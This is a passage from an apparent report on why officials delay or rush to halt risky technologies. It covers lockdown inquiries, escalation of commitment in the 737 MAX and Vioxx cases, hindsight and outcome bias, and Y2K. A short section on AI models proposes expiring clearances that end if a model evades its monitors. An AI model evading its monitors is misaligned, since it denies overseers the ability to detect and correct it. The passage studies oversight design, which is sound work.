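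Norway's commission approved of the early closure but criticised how it was decided. It found that the cabinet, rather than the health directorate, should have made such a far-reaching decision, and that the government had at first paid too little attention to whether the rules respected the constitution and human rights. Denmark's expert review made a related complaint in 2021, that Frederiksen had presented the shutdown as following the health authorities' advice when it was a political decision that went beyond it.

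In Australia the states ordered most lockdowns and school closures, so these decisions fell largely outside the national inquiry's remit. The inquiry's panel praised the early closing of the border but found that later restrictions had often lacked a clear justification. It doubted that the public would accept many of them again. An earlier, privately funded review led by Peter Shergold, a former head of the civil service, could examine the states' decisions. It concluded in 2022 that governments had relied too much on lockdowns and should have kept more schools open.

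New Zealand's royal commission found that the strict lockdown of March 2020 and the effort to eliminate the virus had saved lives, but that some later restrictions and vaccine requirements had caused avoidable harm. A new coalition government, which included parties hostile to those policies, then extended the inquiry with a second phase, due by February 2026, to examine the long Auckland lockdown of 2021 and the vaccine mandates. A government can steer an inquiry towards false alarms or misses by choosing what the inquiry examines.

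None of these inquiries accused its government of locking down too early in the spring of 2020. Complaints about excessive measures mostly concern those that lasted too long in 2021, when governments knew more about the disease and could vaccinate people. The inquiries judged with hindsight, which can make any delay look worse than it did at the time.

In August 2020 New Zealand's High Court ruled that the first nine days of the country's stay-at-home order were justified but unlawful, because the order had no proper legal basis. Spain's Constitutional Court ruled by a single vote in July 2021 that the government had used the wrong emergency power for its lockdown. Neither ruling brought down a government, and two months after the New Zealand decision Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern's party won half of the national vote.

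Italian officials risked prosecution for acting too late. Prosecutors in Bergamo, one of the worst-hit areas in Europe, investigated the former prime minister Giuseppe Conte and his health minister for failing to seal off two towns in early March 2020. The prosecutors' expert, the microbiologist Andrea Crisanti, estimated that sealing them off by February 27 could have prevented more than 4,000 deaths. A special court for ministers dismissed the case in June 2023.

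### What officials paid

At the time, lockdowns helped the leaders who ordered them. Damien Bol and colleagues, in *The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support* (2021), used an online survey that happened to be running in Western Europe in March and April 2020. They compared people who answered just before their country's lockdown with those who answered just after. Support for the party of the prime minister or president, trust in government and satisfaction with democracy all rose after the lockdown.

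This design is hard to interpret because infections were rising at the same time. Dominik Schraff attributed the increase in trust in Dutch survey data to the growing number of cases, and found that the lockdown itself explained little once cases were accounted for. A team led by Catherine De Vries found that Italy's lockdown increased support for governments in France, Germany, Poland and Spain, which had not yet ordered their own. People seem to have rallied to whoever was in charge once they could see the danger.

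That support did not last everywhere. Helios Herrera and colleagues, in *Corona Politics* (2020), tracked leaders' approval in 35 countries and found that it fell when infections accelerated, especially where governments had not imposed strict controls. Governments that put health ahead of short-term economic results kept more support. Leonardo Baccini, Abel Brodeur and Stephen Weymouth found a similar pattern in the 2020 US presidential election. COVID-19 cases reduced Donald Trump's vote, most strongly in places such as states without stay-at-home orders, and the researchers estimated that he would probably have won with 5% fewer cases.

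British polls in 2020 also gave ministers little reason to fear a backlash against a lockdown. YouGov found that 93% of people supported the lockdown the day after Johnson announced it. In April about two-thirds told Ipsos MORI that the government had acted too late. The government's advisers reported that people also supported the January 2021 lockdown but had wanted it sooner. Ministers who delayed because they feared losing public support had misjudged public opinion, at least after people had begun dying.

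Yet the delay did Johnson little political harm either. The Conservatives reached more than 50% in several polls that spring, when the death toll was rising fastest. The discovery that he and others in Downing Street had broken lockdown rules by holding parties did damage him. An earlier breach by his adviser Dominic Cummings, who drove across England during the lockdown, had already reduced confidence in the government, as Daisy Fancourt and colleagues showed in *The Lancet* in 2020. Voters could see and judge the parties more easily than a week's delay, whose effects had to be estimated with a model.

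Opinion of restrictions has cooled in some places. In a Pew Research Center survey in late 2024, roughly four in ten Americans said their area should have had fewer restrictions, and fewer than one in five said it should have had more. Closed businesses stay closed after people's memories of a disease have faded. New Zealand's Labour Party fell from 50% of the vote in 2020 to 27% in 2023, though prices and crime mattered a great deal in that election, and Ardern had already resigned. Premier Daniel Andrews won comfortably in the Australian state of Victoria in November 2022, although its capital, Melbourne, had spent 262 days in lockdown.

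When Hallett published her verdict on delay in November 2025, Johnson had been out of office for more than three years. Bereaved families demanded that he face consequences and accused him of putting his reputation ahead of public safety. The UK government (2026), by then led by a different party, published its formal response on March 25.

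## Escalation of commitment: officials who must reverse their own approval

Escalation of commitment means persisting with a failing course because one chose it oneself. Officials who halt a drug or an aircraft often have to withdraw their own earlier approval, and they may resist the evidence for longer than a newcomer would. Ministers who ordered coronavirus lockdowns had no earlier approval to withdraw.

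Unlike status quo bias, escalation depends on who made the choice, and it can involve a change, such as doubling the budget of a failing project. Persistence can be rational if the future benefits still outweigh the future costs or the bad news is too weak to act on. One way to tell escalation from rational persistence is to give the same evidence to someone who did not make the original choice. If that person would stop and the original chooser would not, escalation is a likely reason.

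### Staw's investment experiment

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to play an executive at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions would get an extra $10 million, while others read that someone else had chosen. They then learned either that the chosen division had recovered over the next five years while the other kept losing money, or the reverse. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two.

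Students who had picked a division that then failed gave it about $13 million of the $20 million. Students in the other three conditions gave the previously chosen division between $8 million and $9.5 million on average. *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making* (Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman, 1984) reported that responsibility had a similar effect when groups made the decisions, which matters for agencies that decide by committee.

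Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, found no escalation among people who had chosen a division that then failed. Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers, writing in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), gave a Polish version of the experiment to 365 people. Personal responsibility made no detectable difference, and participants put more money into whichever division was doing better. The Polish version left out a step in which Staw asked the students who chose a division to justify their choice briefly. That could matter here, because officials who approve a drug or an aircraft usually have to put their reasons in writing.

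A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), partly supported Staw's findings. A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, covering decades of studies, found that people persisted more on average when they were responsible for the first decision. Other factors, such as money already spent, also increased persistence. The average effect of responsibility may be overstated if researchers left experiments that found no effect unpublished. Responsibility probably encourages persistence, but less reliably than the original experiment suggested.

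*Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) reports three experiments on people responsible for a failing choice. They looked for unfavourable information as readily as other people did, but they judged the evidence for carrying on more favourably, which partly explained why they reinvested more. An official with this bias would read every safety report and still conclude that the case for a halt was weak.

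Escalation of commitment may come from liking the chosen option rather than from needing to defend oneself. In *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009), people who agreed with the first choice but had not made it persisted about as much as those who had. If preference is the cause, replacing the official who approved a technology with a colleague who also favoured it would change little.

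### Bankers and their bad loans

Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, studied whether responsibility for bad loans affects how bankers deal with them. A banker who has made a bad loan can admit the loss by writing the loan off, or keep hoping that the borrower will pay. In records from 132 California banks over nine years, banks tended to set aside more money for loan losses and write off more bad loans after senior managers had left. Escalation predicts this, because the new managers did not have to admit a mistake of their own.

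Another explanation is that new managers can blame early losses on their predecessors and take credit for the recovery, which gives them a reason to write off loans that might still be repaid. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* (2018), a study of Indian banks, also notes that incoming chief executives know less about a bank's risks and may change its policies for that reason. In each case, a change of personnel still changes the decision. A new regulator could have the same incentives as a new manager, and could halt a safe technology while blaming the person who approved it.

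### The price of admitting a mistake

An official who halts a technology they approved appears to admit a mistake. ESCP, a business school, claims that few things hurt a decision-maker's reputation more than publicly going back on a decision. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2022) offers some support, since people in its experiments placed more trust in decision-makers who persisted. But decision-makers were as likely to persist in private as in public, possibly because they had already absorbed how others would judge them. Letting officials reverse themselves quietly may therefore not be enough to overcome their reluctance.

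This cost can be added to the official's halting threshold. Let *A* be the blame for admitting that the approval was a mistake. The official pays it for any halt, even a correct one, so the expected blame for halting becomes (1 − *p*)*F* + *A*. Continuing still brings *pM*, so the official halts when

*p* > (*F* + *A*) / (*F* + *M*).

Using the earlier blame figures of 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a miss, an admission that adds 1 to the blame for halting raises the threshold from 20% to 40%. The approver may also expect more blame than an outsider for a miss, but that blame would have to rise from 4 to 9 to bring the threshold back to 20%.

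A first accident raises *p* because it is evidence of danger, but it also raises *A*, because an official who halts the technology now concedes that the approval may have led to deaths. If *A* rose to 3, the official would not halt until the chance of disaster reached 80%, and at 4 no evidence would persuade them to halt.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down on a signal from a single sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and the pilots' manual did not describe it.

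On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault while Boeing worked on new software. In December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, a fleet of some 4,800 MAX aircraft would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency did not ground the MAX, and the public learned of the estimate only when a US House committee released it a year later.

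Most of the fifteen estimated crashes lay decades ahead, so the case for an immediate halt was weaker than the total suggests. If each aircraft flew for 30 years, the estimate works out at one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Airlines had about 350 of the aircraft at the time, so the chance of a crash in the five months or so before the expected fix was only about 1.5%. An official with no part in the certification might have accepted that risk rather than ground the fleet for months. But the estimate itself was weak, because one aircraft from a small, new fleet had already crashed and the FAA was counting on pilots to handle a fault that a crew had just failed to control.

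On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing all 157 people aboard. Other authorities then acted before the FAA.

| Date | Authorities that grounded the aircraft | The FAA's position |
|---|---|---|
| March 11 | China, then Indonesia | The MAX is still airworthy |
| March 12 | Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union, among others | The data give no basis for a grounding |
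| March 13 | Canada, then the United States | Grounded, because of new evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracking |

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX after most other authorities had, which fits escalation of commitment. The others had also approved the plane, but they had relied largely on the FAA's work, so grounding it embarrassed them less. The FAA also asked for proof of danger, as NASA's managers had before the Challenger launch.

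But no country had grounded the aircraft after the Lion Air crash. Regulators with little error of their own to admit made the same choice as the FAA, although they had not seen its risk estimate. Daniel Elwell, the acting head of the FAA, joined its leadership after the certification, so he was not defending his own decision. Any escalation would have come from the agency's loyalty to its past work or from the staff who advised him.

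Poor information explains much of the delay. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Industry influence may also have contributed. The House committee concluded in September 2020 that the FAA's oversight had been grossly insufficient and that its managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected. National interests may have mattered too, since Boeing is an American manufacturer and China was in a trade dispute with the United States. The evidence does not separate these motives from reluctance to reverse a certification, and several may have contributed.

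The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding and a redesign of its software. By then the grounding was clearly not a false alarm, but officials had waited for proof before ordering it, and a second crash happened in the meantime.

### Vioxx

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 patients compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, and found roughly five times as many heart attacks among those taking Vioxx, 20 against 4. Merck, which made Vioxx, argued that naproxen had prevented heart attacks. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of them, far more than aspirin does. But the numbers were small and no group had taken a placebo, so the trial could not show how much of the difference was due to each drug. The FDA and Merck negotiated over the label until April 2002, when they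 added a caution about heart risks.

In 2004 David Graham, an FDA epidemiologist, completed a study of patient records that linked high doses of Vioxx to about three times the usual risk of serious heart disease. He said his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions. Merck withdrew Vioxx that September because of the results of a placebo-controlled trial, before the FDA had acted to remove it.

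Graham told the Senate Finance Committee in November that the division that approves a drug tends to treat it as its own child and respond to later safety warnings with denial. That division also decided what to do about the drug after approval, which he called an inherent conflict of interest. His own office could only advise. FDA managers rejected his account and said the agency had responded properly to the evidence it had.

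His testimony describes escalation almost exactly, but he was a party to the dispute, and Vioxx is a mixed example. Merck had more invested in the drug than anyone at the FDA, with sales of about $2.5 billion a year, yet it withdrew Vioxx within about a week of learning the trial result. Strong evidence overcame the company's commitment, though fear of lawsuits may have helped. The FDA also lacked the power to order new studies or impose a label change, so some of the delay would have happened even under officials who had played no part in approving the drug.

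Industry ties visibly affected at least one vote. In February 2005, an advisory committee voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market, though Merck never brought it back. Reporters then found that ten members had financial links to the companies involved. Without those ten, the vote would have been 14 to 8 against. The committee had not approved Vioxx in the first place, so escalation cannot explain the split vote.

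### Separating the approver from the halter

After the Vioxx hearings, Senators Charles Grassley and Christopher Dodd proposed a separate centre within the FDA to oversee drugs after approval, but Congress did not adopt it. In 2006 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, made the weaker recommendation that the FDA's safety office and the office that approves drugs share authority over safety decisions after approval. A 2007 law gave the FDA power to require further studies and label changes, but left approval and withdrawal in the same agency.

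An official who did not approve the technology can halt it without admitting a mistake. In the example, this lowers the threshold for halting from 40% to 20%. Such an official should also be less inclined to judge the evidence in the technology's favour. The FDA asked for the Elevidys halt only after a critic of the drug's approvals had replaced the official who granted them.

There is little workplace evidence on whether it helps to have different people make the first decision and later ones. Dunegan tested this in a functioning organisation rather than on students and found only conditional support. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of replications, lists a 2022 study of whether changing the person responsible reduces escalation, with mixed results. Changing the person will also fail if the new person likes the technology or depends on the approver for information and advice.

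A separate office for halting products can be too quick to halt them. Officials who approve drugs hear from patients who need them, but an office that only looks for harm gets little credit for a drug that works. If it felt only a fifth of the usual blame for a false alarm, the probability of harm at which it would halt a product would fall from 20% to about 5%. The lower threshold would be better for a possible catastrophe but too low for a modest hazard, for which 20% might be right. The office would also lack some of the knowledge that reviewers gained while approving the product, and would need time to learn it during an emergency.

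Officials who halt a technology can also become attached to their own record. In experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that wrongly continuing a project and wrongly abandoning one had different effects on how the managers treated the next project. Officials who had just ordered a halt over a notorious false alarm might approach the next warning differently from officials who had just missed a disaster.

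### Approved AI models

An AI company that releases its own model is both applicant and approver, and would also decide whether to halt it. Halting the model would cost the company revenue and might also suggest that its safety tests had failed. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts, a researcher who had judged a training run safe could have to decide whether an alert about it is a false alarm. Someone from another team could decide instead, if they understood the run well enough to act within half an hour.

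AI companies replace their models often, so unlike Boeing, they can withdraw a dangerous product by releasing a safer version and calling it an upgrade. This lets them admit less error. It helps only if a safer version is ready, and it does nothing about copies of the old model that have already left the company's control.

A government that tested a model and cleared it for release would face the same problem. If it later halted the model, people would ask what its testers had missed, an embarrassment it would avoid if it had never cleared the model. But testing gives officials knowledge that they would otherwise have to get from the company during a crisis. A secretary of Homeland Security who used the proposed AI Kill Switch Act to halt a model that another department had tested and cleared would be overruling a colleague, which is easier than reversing one's own decision but still awkward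 within one administration.

Governments could also let officials halt a technology without admitting that they were wrong to approve it. A clearance could expire after six months, so that refusing to renew it on new evidence would not mean the first decision was wrong. It could also list the events that would end it, such as a model evading its monitors. An official who halted the model after such an event would be following the terms of the original approval.

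Some experimental evidence supports setting conditions in advance. The 1992 study covered in FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* found that people persisted less when they had set a minimum target and agreed to change course if the project missed it. The study also recommended judging people on how they made a decision rather than on the result, but a 2021 attempt to replicate that part failed.

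## Hindsight and outcome bias in judging a decision to halt

Officials decide whether to halt a technology without knowing what will happen, but their critics usually judge them after the outcome is known. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows it. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

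Suppose a regulator lets an AI system run because the best evidence puts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 0.05%. That is half of society's threshold for halting in the earlier example, so the decision is right. Then the disaster happens. A critic with hindsight bias says anyone could have seen that the risk was far higher than 0.05%. A critic with outcome bias accepts the figure but still calls the decision bad because so many people were hurt. The regulator's records of the evidence might persuade the first critic but not the second, who already accepts the estimate.

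### How knowing the outcome changes judgment

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original 1975 paper, describes the classic experiment on hindsight bias. Israeli students read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the account and estimated the chances of four possible endings. Four other groups each also read that a different one of these endings had happened, so three of them read something false.

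Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. False endings had the same effect. For example, the average estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among students who read that the Gurkhas had won. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, which covered four events, students who read an ending gave it a higher chance than those who read none, by 10.8 percentage points on average. When he told another 80 students to answer as if they did not know the ending, the gap was still 9.2 points.

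The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.8 out of 7 for importance, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." An investigator who knows that a system failed will probably think a memo predicting the failure was more important than it seemed when it arrived among many others.

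Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 papers on the subject, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a small average correlation of 0.17. This means a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will rate it as more likely than one who doesn't about 60% of the time.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiment have given mixed results. According to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, Chen and colleagues replicated the result in 2021 with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. Their printed confidence interval, from 0.07 to 0.37, is probably a misprint, because an interval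 centred on 0.12 with that upper limit would include zero. FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024, but its title and summary are so similar to the Brazilian study's that the two may describe the same data.

The evidence for outcome bias is more consistent. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions that differed only in who made them and how they turned out. The students rated the same decision higher when it succeeded. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated one of the cases in a preregistered study of 692 people, each of whom read one version.

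In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition can have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. Even if only survivors gain the extra five years, patients live about 13.8 more years on average with the operation and 10 without it, so the operation is a good bet. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated a doctor's decision to operate at 1.81 if the patient survived and 0.45 if the operation failed, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision, the gap was 0.77.

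Participants had to answer a question about the 8% figure correctly before they could continue, so a misunderstanding of the risk cannot explain the gap. Even among the 44 participants who said outcomes should not count, the gap was 0.64. People judged a failure more harshly when a doctor had chosen for the patient than when the patient had chosen, and an official who halts a technology also chooses for other people. But Aiyer and colleagues tested only one case, and the original study found much smaller gaps for that case, 0.53 for the doctor and 0.21 for the patient. The original study showed each student both outcomes, which may have encouraged consistent answers.

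An outsider can still learn something about a decision from its outcome. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises courts for failing to consider systematically when a result is evidence of how good a decision was. If one official in ten is careless, and disasters happen to 1% of careless officials and 0.1% of careful ones, then a disaster raises the chance that the official was careless from 10% to about 53%. Voters who cannot see the files can reasonably suspect the official. Investigators who can see them need to rely on the result much less.

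### A flood before and after

The experiment closest to a decision about halting concerns a city's precaution against flooding. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides. The students learned that Duluth had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to pay an operator to watch it through the winter, when no boats used the river. An operator could prevent a flood by raising the bridge if ice or debris jammed under it.

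The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so under the instructions the city should hire the operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. Witnesses testified that the river had risen to dangerous levels in 5 of the past 60 years, but never as high as the bridge.

One group heard this evidence at a planning meeting and decided whether to hire the operator. The others heard it at a trial, after the city had decided not to hire the operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to use only what the city could have known when it decided. The judge also warned some of them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently.

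| What the students judged | Students | Share who said the city should have an operator |
|---|---|---|
| The choice, before any flood | 25 | 24% |
| The same choice, after a flood | 26 | 57.7% |
| The same choice, after a flood and a warning about hindsight | 25 | 56.0% |

Most of those who knew about the flood thought the city was negligent, although three-quarters of those who did not know would have made the same choice as the city. The warning made no detectable difference, but with so few students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

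Hindsight may not fully explain the result. People at a planning meeting estimate a risk, while people at a trial assign blame, and the trial format may have made students harsher. They were also undergraduates who decided alone, without a jury's discussion. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that the students at the trial also gave higher estimates of the probability of a flood. According to Bigus and Georgiou, later studies of negligence have also found that people who know about the harm judge it more foreseeable and the defendant more careless, and the bias grows with the severity of the harm.

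Hindsight therefore raises *M*, the blame an official expects for a miss. If the *M* of 4 in the earlier example did not include hindsight, multiplying it by 2.4 (the ratio of 57.7% to 24%) would lower the official's threshold from 20% to about 9%. This is a rough guess, but it agrees with Kamin and Rachlinski's prediction that people who expect courts to judge them in hindsight will spend too much on precautions. For a very large disaster, the lower threshold would be closer to society's.

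Hindsight can also make a halt look foolish. In Fischhoff's first experiment, students who had read about one ending were more likely to call another ending impossible (11.5% compared with 8.0%). If nothing seems to have justified a halt, its critics may likewise decide there was never any danger.

### Halts that leave no evidence

When officials fail to halt a dangerous technology, everyone sees the disaster that follows. If they do halt it, no disaster follows, whether the halt prevented one or the alarm was false. The public often cannot tell these two cases apart, so an official can be blamed for a halt that saved thousands of lives.

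The halting threshold can include this problem. Let *u* be the probability that the public takes a justified halt for a false alarm. A halt then brings blame *F* if the technology was safe, which has probability 1 − *p*, and also if it was dangerous but the public does not realise it, which has probability *pu*. The official halts when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F* + *puF*, that is, when *p* > *F* / (*M* + *F*(1 − *u*)).

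If the public recognises every justified halt, *u* is 0 and the formula is unchanged. If it recognises none, *u* is 1 and the threshold becomes *F*/*M*.

| Blame for a false alarm and for a miss | Threshold if *u* = 0 | Threshold if *u* = 0.5 | Threshold if *u* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4, as in the main example | 20% | 22% | 25% |
| 1.8 and 4, with omission bias | 31% | 37% | 45% |
| 1 and 1, as for a drug that patients depend on | 50% | 67% | The official never halts |

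The effect is modest when officials fear a miss much more than a false alarm, raising the threshold for halting only from 20% to 25% in the main example. It is severe when they fear both equally, because officials who expect at least as much blame for any halt, justified or not, as for a disaster have no selfish reason ever to halt.

Officials also lose credit they might have earned when the public doesn't recognise that a halt was justified. If a recognised halt brings credit *C*, the threshold becomes *F* / (*M* + (1 − *u*)(*F* + *C*)). If the credit is as large as the blame for a miss, so that *C* = 4, the official halts at 11% when the public always recognises a justified halt and at 25% when it never does. Frances Kelsey's credit for holding back thalidomide depended on the public recognising that she was right.

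### The Y2K repairs

The repair of the world's computers before January 1, 2000 is a well-known case of a precaution whose success looks like a false alarm. Many older programs stored the year as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900, so governments and companies spent years finding and correcting these dates. Although this was not a halt, it left the public with the same uncertainty about whether the precaution had been needed. Estimates of the worldwide cost started at about $300 billion, and the US Department of Commerce put American spending at about $100 billion.

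Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Critics soon argued that the danger from the Y2K bug had been exaggerated, because Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent far less on preparing for it and also had no serious trouble. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that, for most systems, it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever failed. Programmers who had made the repairs replied that they had corrected real faults. A US Senate committee concluded in February 2000 that the effort had averted a crisis.

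The comparison between countries is weaker than it looks, because countries that spent less often relied less on computers and could use software that American and British firms had already corrected. It still suggests that some repairs were unnecessary. Both sides may be right about different systems, since a fault in a bank's central records could do far more damage than one in an office printer.

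Computers that nobody had repaired properly provide more direct evidence. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, used a program that miscalculated pregnant women's ages after the date changed to 2000. More than 150 women received wrong results from a test for the risk of Down's syndrome before staff discovered the fault. Engineers could also set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a program and see whether it failed.

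An official who halts an AI system could do something similar by having engineers test it in isolation and publishing the results. That would lower *u* if the tests showed dangerous behaviour. But the tests might be unsafe, and a system that behaves well in isolation might still have been dangerous outside it.

The officials behind the Y2K repairs suffered little from doubts about whether the work had been needed. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American repairs for President Bill Clinton, went on to run the District of Columbia's administration and later the US tax agency. Thousands of organisations had paid for the same precaution from their own budgets, so the cost created no obvious victims and critics had no single decision to attack. A halt that takes a popular system away from its users would probably bring more blame.

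### Who appoints inquiries, and when

An inquiry can correct a hasty public judgment or give it official support. In Britain, a minister usually decides whether to hold a public inquiry, chooses its chair and sets its terms of reference, the list of questions it must answer. The minister may belong to the government whose decisions the inquiry will examine, as Boris Johnson did when he appointed Baroness Hallett to chair the inquiry into the pandemic.

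Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2010), in *Reflection in the shadow of blame*, used British data to study when governments appoint inquiries after a crisis. Short-term blame avoidance, media attention and the government's popularity all strongly influenced the decision. A disaster that gets little coverage may therefore go unexamined, even if people could learn from it.

*If They Get It Right* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2006) tested whether appointing an inquiry changes whom people hold responsible, using two online experiments with 474 British citizens. The results did not support the idea that an inquiry reduces blame for the minister who appoints it. Ministers may be mistaken about this benefit, or they may value the delay, since they can decline to comment until the inquiry reports.

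Misses are much more likely than false alarms to prompt an inquiry, though there seems to be no count of how many inquiries examine each. A miss has a date, a death toll and bereaved families who demand answers, whereas a false alarm may be impossible to identify, and the losses it causes may be spread across millions of people. Flinders (2024), in *The New Politics of Public Inquiries*, welcomes a House of Lords committee's view that inquiries should help people to heal as well as allocate blame and learn lessons. That purpose gives governments another reason to hold inquiries after misses, which leave more people in mourning.

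Inquiries sometimes examine halts, such as the Danish mink cull and the long Auckland lockdown. In both cases, people who had lost a great deal could identify the decision that caused their losses. When no such group exists, an official can expect a formal investigation of a miss but probably not of a false alarm. Because most investigations start from a disaster, their recommendations will tend to favour more caution.

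Inquiries generally try to judge officials by what they knew at the time. They reconstruct who received which document on which day and ask witnesses how the risk looked then, as the Presidential Commission on the Challenger disaster and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry did. Kamin and Rachlinski's results suggest that trying is not enough to prevent hindsight bias, because their students had similar instructions and still judged the city harshly.

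One remedy is to let people judge a decision before they learn the result. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors would decide whether the defendant was negligent without knowing about the harm. They doubt it would work, since jurors would guess that an accident had led to the trial. Members of an inquiry have the same problem, because they know the government appointed them to investigate a disaster.

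But an inquiry could give outside experts the files without the outcome, mixed with files on similar decisions that turned out well. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) used a related design in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*. Groups of doctors in England and Wales discussed a real patient's history that ended in a suicide, a homicide or no incident, depending on the group. Hiding the outcome would be harder after a famous disaster, since the experts would recognise the case.

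Another approach is to ask for two judgments. In an experiment reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people first judged how likely an outcome looked in hindsight, averaging 58.9%, and then how likely it would have looked beforehand, averaging 49.2%. The drop was about enough to cancel the usual bias. This conflicts with Fischhoff's finding that people could not ignore an outcome they knew. Asking for both figures may help by reminding people that the two should differ, but an inquiry under pressure from bereaved families might not adjust its views so easily.

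### Judging the process and keeping records

Officials might decide better if they expected others to judge their reasoning instead of the result. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in 1999 and found that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought only under particular conditions. Before people form an opinion, they must learn that they will have to explain themselves, and they should not know what their audience wants to hear. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and want to know how people reached the decision.

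When an official is deciding whether to halt a popular technology, the company, its customers and the government have usually made their views clear, and most of them care about the result. The official may delay or leave the decision to someone else, as people who had to justify their decisions did in Tetlock and Boettger's drug study.

Judging people by their results can work better than judging them by their methods when there are many results. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability, and those held accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for their methods. Forecasters make many predictions, so luck tends to even out, but an official may decide only once whether to halt a dangerous technology. If the risk of disaster is 5%, a reckless decision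 to continue will turn out well 19 times in 20, so the result is weak evidence of whether the decision was sound.

Judging the process also doesn't remove outcome bias if the review happens after the result. In the study by Aiyer and colleagues, people knew exactly how the doctor's choice compared with the alternative and still rated it lower when the patient died. Reviewers would avoid this if they examined a sample of decisions each year, including decisions to continue, before anyone knew how they would turn out. But officials might then focus on completing the paperwork, as the shuttle programme's signed certificates show.

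A record made at the time at least preserves what officials believed. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events during President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, if they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. Officials' memories probably change in the same way, so an inquiry that relies on testimony given years later may hear from witnesses who sincerely believe they foresaw the disaster.

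A useful record would include the estimated probability of disaster, the evidence for that estimate, what would change the official's mind, and the reasons for the opposite choice. Kamin and Rachlinski note that successful attempts to reduce hindsight bias made people write down why other outcomes might have happened, whereas their own warning only asked students to imagine those outcomes.

Records can also bring blame, as the FAA's crash estimate for the 737 MAX did. An official who records a 5% chance of catastrophe and lets the technology run anyway leaves proof of a decision that most people would condemn. This may lead officials to halt sooner or to leave the number out.

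### Legal protection for good-faith decisions

Courts can punish officials for reassuring the public as well as for failing to act. In 2012, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison over the 2009 earthquake that killed about 300 people in L'Aquila. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (2016) treats the verdict as an example of hindsight bias, since nobody could have predicted the earthquake. Prosecutors objected mainly to the reassurance given to residents, which is a fairer complaint than failing to predict the earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced the official's sentence to two years.

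Legal protection for honest mistakes can reduce this fear, and evidence from medicine shows that it changes behaviour. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue over their treatment. Doctors spent about 5% less on hospital care for these patients, with no measurable harm to their health. Some of the extra care that other patients received was probably meant to guard against lawsuits.

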